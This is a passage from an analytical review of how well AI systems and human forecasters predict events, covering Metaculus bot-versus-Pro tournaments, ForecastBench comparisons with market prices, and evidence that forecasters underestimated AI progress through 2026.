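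The 51.5 pools older and newer models, so it does not show the level of the best models in 2026. Bastani and colleagues found that the best scores on market questions without the price were improving by 0.036 Brier points a year, more than twice as fast as those on the tournament leaderboard. Neither ForecastBench post gives a figure for the best current model without the price. The nearest substitute is Li, Li and Cong's test of Claude models on Polymarket questions, where the best score was 0.183. That would convert to an index of about 57, but the questions were different and the score was not adjusted for difficulty. The institute told Dominus that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard, the part of ForecastBench closest to direct asking.

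Dominus also compared each entry with the price in its prompt. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests, which is needed because a few entries out of hundreds will look good by luck. Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did beat the price in uncorrected tests. Dominus argued that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it was leading the same leaderboard, so luck could have helped to select it.

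A good independent forecaster would often agree with an accurate market, so a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the price was copied. The experiment comparing forecasts made with and without the price is better evidence, but it covers only ForecastBench's own models. Systems like Cassi's have no matching run without the price.

### Bots against Pros on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a live series called FutureEval that avoids two of Good Judgment's objections. It recruits human experts again for each tournament, and they can discuss the questions. Metaculus selects these experts, called Pro Forecasters, for their track record. In spring 2026, ten Pros had three days for each question and could see each other's forecasts and comments. The bots (automated forecasters) answered during the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said.

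To choose a bot team, Metaculus ranks the bots on questions that the Pros do not answer and takes the best ten. It then combines each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and compares the two teams with a head-to-head score:

Score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave an event 80%, the Pros gave it 90%, and it happened, the score is 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or −11.8. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better.

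| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, in relative terms. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported in September that the shortfall was about 1% by spring 2026. Good Judgment had cited the Pros' large lead as support in July, before Metaculus published that result.

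*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a still smaller gap for the summer, 0.26 points with a p-value of 0.935. Those figures imply a standard error of about three points, so the true gap could be around six points in either direction. The improvement since 2025 is much too large to be chance, but the change from spring to summer could easily be.

In the summer, four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, and Pros would have taken six of the top ten places in a joint ranking, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. A team of all 274 scored −12.08.

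Bots have also done well against the public in the Metaculus Cup. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. The Cup had not yet finished, and de Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the bots. A year earlier, though, de Neufville had written that the best language models still could not compete with the best human forecasters.

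### How much comes from the system

Metaculus also runs its own bots, which use nearly the same prompt with different models. Each bot gets more help than direct asking provides, because it receives a summary of recent news and combines five forecasts into one answer. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but as more elaborate systems overtook them, their top rank fell to 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

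Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good system improves forecasts as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the top five systems beat a simpler bot by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, which compares each forecaster with the others. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. Dividing the systems' lead by that rate gives 6 to 12 months, with a midpoint of nine.

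The estimate probably overstates how well a typical system does, since the five best out of more than a hundred are likely to have had some luck. It also understates how much better a top system does than direct asking, because the simpler bot already had news and combined five forecasts. Alexander put general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems in November 2026, but gave no calculation.

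Removing a system's search can do far more damage. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench questions, but those questions had already been settled, and the paper reports leakage in 1.65% of the search results. In a small live test on 64 prediction-market questions in August 2025, the system had a Brier score of 0.100. According to the Metaculus review, removing search in a live test made the Brier score 3.6 times worse. If that was the same test, the score without search was about 0.36, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

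A score that bad requires many confident mistakes, so it may reflect this system more than language models in general. The system's last step is Platt scaling, and a formula suited to well-informed forecasts can make uninformed ones much too confident. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, bots that ran DeepSeek-R1 with different kinds of search had much less dramatic results. The version with the news service AskNews did better than the version with no research, but their error ranges overlapped.

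## Forecasts about AI itself

The best forecasting systems now roughly match top human forecasters on general questions, such as those about elections, prices and sports records, but that skill may not carry over to questions about AI. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, an essay Sempere published in November 2023, explains why even good forecasters struggle to predict AI progress.

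One reason is slow feedback. Forecasters improve by checking their predictions and adjusting, but they can't check a forecast about 2035 until then. Many of the concepts are also vague. Misha Yagudin, who contributed to the essay, knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). Even the price of computing is hard to determine. If a chip maker invests $1 billion in an AI company, which then spends the money on the investor's chips, it's unclear what the chips really cost.

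Other questions, such as whether AI will permanently disempower humanity, resolve too late to be useful. Some also distort incentives. A forecaster competing for prize money has little reason to predict that AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because the prize would be worth less if the prediction came true.

Sempere also worried that short-term forecasting rewards people for predicting no change. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance each year and happens once in 50 years. A forecaster who says 2% every year has a squared error of 0.0004 in each of the 49 years without a disaster and 0.9604 in the year of the disaster, for a total of 0.98. A forecaster who always says 0% has a total of 1.00. The first forecaster does better by only 0.02 over the 50 years. Until the disaster happens, the second has the better record, and there is an 82% chance that any given decade will pass without one.

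Metaculus's prompt for its own bots includes the advice that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome." This is sensible for most questions, but it could make forecasts less accurate on questions about AI records, which are often broken within months.

### The record on AI progress

According to Alexander, top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of several mathematics problems with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month.

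That miss has a squared error of 0.9025, close to the maximum of 1, but a single miss cannot show bad calibration. The forecast was also in line with expert opinion. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years.

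A series of misses in the same direction would be better evidence. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Company leaders instead expected progress too soon, and what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

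Todd's own forecasts were also too low. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd had been unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one.

However, the timing of Todd's review exaggerates the pattern. Many of the forecasts were for the end of 2026, but Todd scored them in October. By then, AI could already have passed a forecast, showing that it was too low, but a forecast AI hadn't reached could still come true by the end of the year. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion, for example, may still turn out to be too high.

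A study of questions that had already settled found the same tendency. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind ForecastBench, collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that settled by mid-2025. The institute's companion post, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress. Language models did much better than participants expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. This is the most direct evidence that forecasting skill on other subjects does not fully carry over to AI, at least in people.

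People who expected rapid progress made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Many of these people were early in AI careers. Half the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Quantity | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
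| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. The forecasters underestimated revenue by nearly half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three.

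Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in that survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about having been too optimistic on nearly every test but far too pessimistic about revenue, which Cotra had predicted would be $17 billion. For 2026, Cotra was about 80% confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Navier–Stokes proof makes that forecast look too pessimistic as well.

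*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, overestimated how fast AI would progress. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, or 75% when each prediction, rather than each category, was given equal weight. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, though OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario's forecast. By July 2026, newer data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%.

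Older evidence does not show that forecasters consistently underestimate AI progress either. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

Alexander reports that some experts don't think AI poses a special problem for forecasters. Their view is reasonable, partly because many of the misses are related. A single advance that makes models better at reasoning can raise scores in mathematics, coding and cybersecurity together, so ten low forecasts may all come from failing to foresee one advance. Simple trends also did fairly well. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), extrapolating from the trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated later progress, and the models that beat the trend were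 all reasoning models.

That argument is harder to apply to the superforecasters, who did worse than subject experts on the same AI questions. There is fairly strong evidence that superforecasters and the public are biased towards predicting slow progress, but much weaker evidence of this bias in people who follow AI closely and extrapolate its trends.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who are good at forecasting AI capabilities have a worse record on politics, geopolitics and culture. In Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, most of the technical forecasts held up, but most of the political ones did not. Nardo expects politics to increasingly influence how AI develops.

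### How models do on AI questions

All of this evidence is about human forecasters, except the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem, which came partly from AI forecasters. There is very little evidence on how well models or bots forecast AI. AI was one of 17 subjects in the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, but the published results give no separate score for the AI questions.

The category closest to AI in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025) is technology. Given no news, GPT-5 got 68% of the technology questions right, compared with 84% for geopolitics and 56% for finance. Each category had only 25 questions, so the gap between technology and geopolitics is four questions.

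Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific events, about a quarter of them in AI. In one task, the models judged whether a described advance would happen by a given date. Some descriptions matched real advances, and others were altered versions that had not happened. No model got more than 52.6% right, and accuracy was close to 50% in every field.

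The team also gave people and GPT-4o the same background evidence on 100 AI events. People got 73.0% of the yes/no questions right and GPT-4o got 52.5%. But the people answered after many of the events had happened, and some may have vaguely remembered the outcome, even though the team told them to skip any they recognised. GPT-4o is also an old model.

When asked for dates, all six models tended to predict that advances would come later than they did. The median error was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o. But the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its test events all fell within about seven months. A guess could be years too late but only a few months too early, so even an unbiased forecaster would guess late on average. The models dated AI advances more accurately than advances in biology, chemistry,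 physics or medicine.

One question from the same project avoids this problem because the team asked it before the answer was known. In April 2026, when the best score on OSWorld-Verified was 79.6%, the team asked the models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed that mark in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. This is just one question, though, and it could be resolved so soon only because progress was fast.

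For newer models, the best evidence comes from predictions of individual experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, ran the modified programs, and asked five models to predict the resulting scores (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*). Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49).

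Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too bold by one measure, although Bansal and colleagues concluded that all five models underestimate large changes. When a program's score improved by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. But a forecaster who can foresee only part of the outcome should predict less than the most extreme results. If the forecasts are calibrated, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals R², which here is 0.49. The actual slope was 0.61, so the real changes averaged about 80% (0.49/0.61) of the size that Opus 5.5 predicted.

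### Out-of-date knowledge

An old knowledge cutoff should harm forecasts most in a fast-moving field like AI, where two-year-old test scores don't give a useful base rate the way two-year-old election records do. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 2% to 24% during December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. A model whose training data ended that November would start from 2% and could badly underestimate later scores, even if it judged the rate of improvement well.

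The revenue forecasts in Epoch AI's review show how much an outdated starting point can affect a forecast. The survey used a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the survey's figure. Applying the same growth to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so a gap of a few months could explain around 40% of the error.

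Models also get worse at forecasting general news as their training data ages. On the Daily Oracle benchmark, their performance fell by 21.5% on true/false questions and 11.3% on multiple-choice questions over four years. Giving them news articles reduced the decline but did not remove it. The benchmark does not show how large the effect is for questions about AI.

Search can also introduce mistakes. Karkar and Chopra asked a model whether applications for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would open in March. The model correctly answered yes without news, but when given news it took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show and answered no.

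### Forecasts for decisions

Sempere complained that forecasts about AI were rarely tied to decisions. One Metaculus question, for instance, was about how many papers on language processing would appear by 2030. Someone choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if the policy goes ahead and if it doesn't. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional forecasts around late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now preparing a new test.

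Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. In an invented example, a safety law cuts the chance of a serious AI accident from 40% to 30% in a dangerous year and from 4% to 3% in a calm one. Both kinds of year are equally likely, but governments pass the law in 80% of dangerous years and only 20% of calm ones. The chance of an accident is then about 25% in years with the law and 11% in years without it. Both forecasts are correct, but comparing them makes the law appear to double the risk, when it reduces the risk by a quarter in each kind of year.

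The solution is to compare similar years, and Alexander suggests that AI forecasters could do this by estimating many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations, too many for a human team. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes a separate tool that forecasts the outcome of each option in a choice the user controls. These forecasts are hard to check because only one option happens. The institute is therefore using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

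Decisions also require precisely worded questions, and writing these took a lot of work when Sempere's essay appeared. Models can now do much of it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used models with web search to draft 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other models checked the drafts for ambiguity and difficulty, and 1,499 passed. Three copies of a Gemini-based program later looked up each answer, with Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties.

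After a human expert checked 100 of the results, the team estimated that about 96% of the questions were usable, compared with about 92% on Metaculus, and that the system settled about 95% correctly. Outside forecasters rejected 8% of another sample as ambiguous or flawed. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so settling all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

Bosse and colleagues' questions covered subjects such as regulation, markets and hurricanes, but AI was not among the 12 main topics. The same method could produce many AI questions if it started from research papers and company announcements. However, their questions all resolved within about three months, and writing questions faster would not make answers about 2035 available any sooner.
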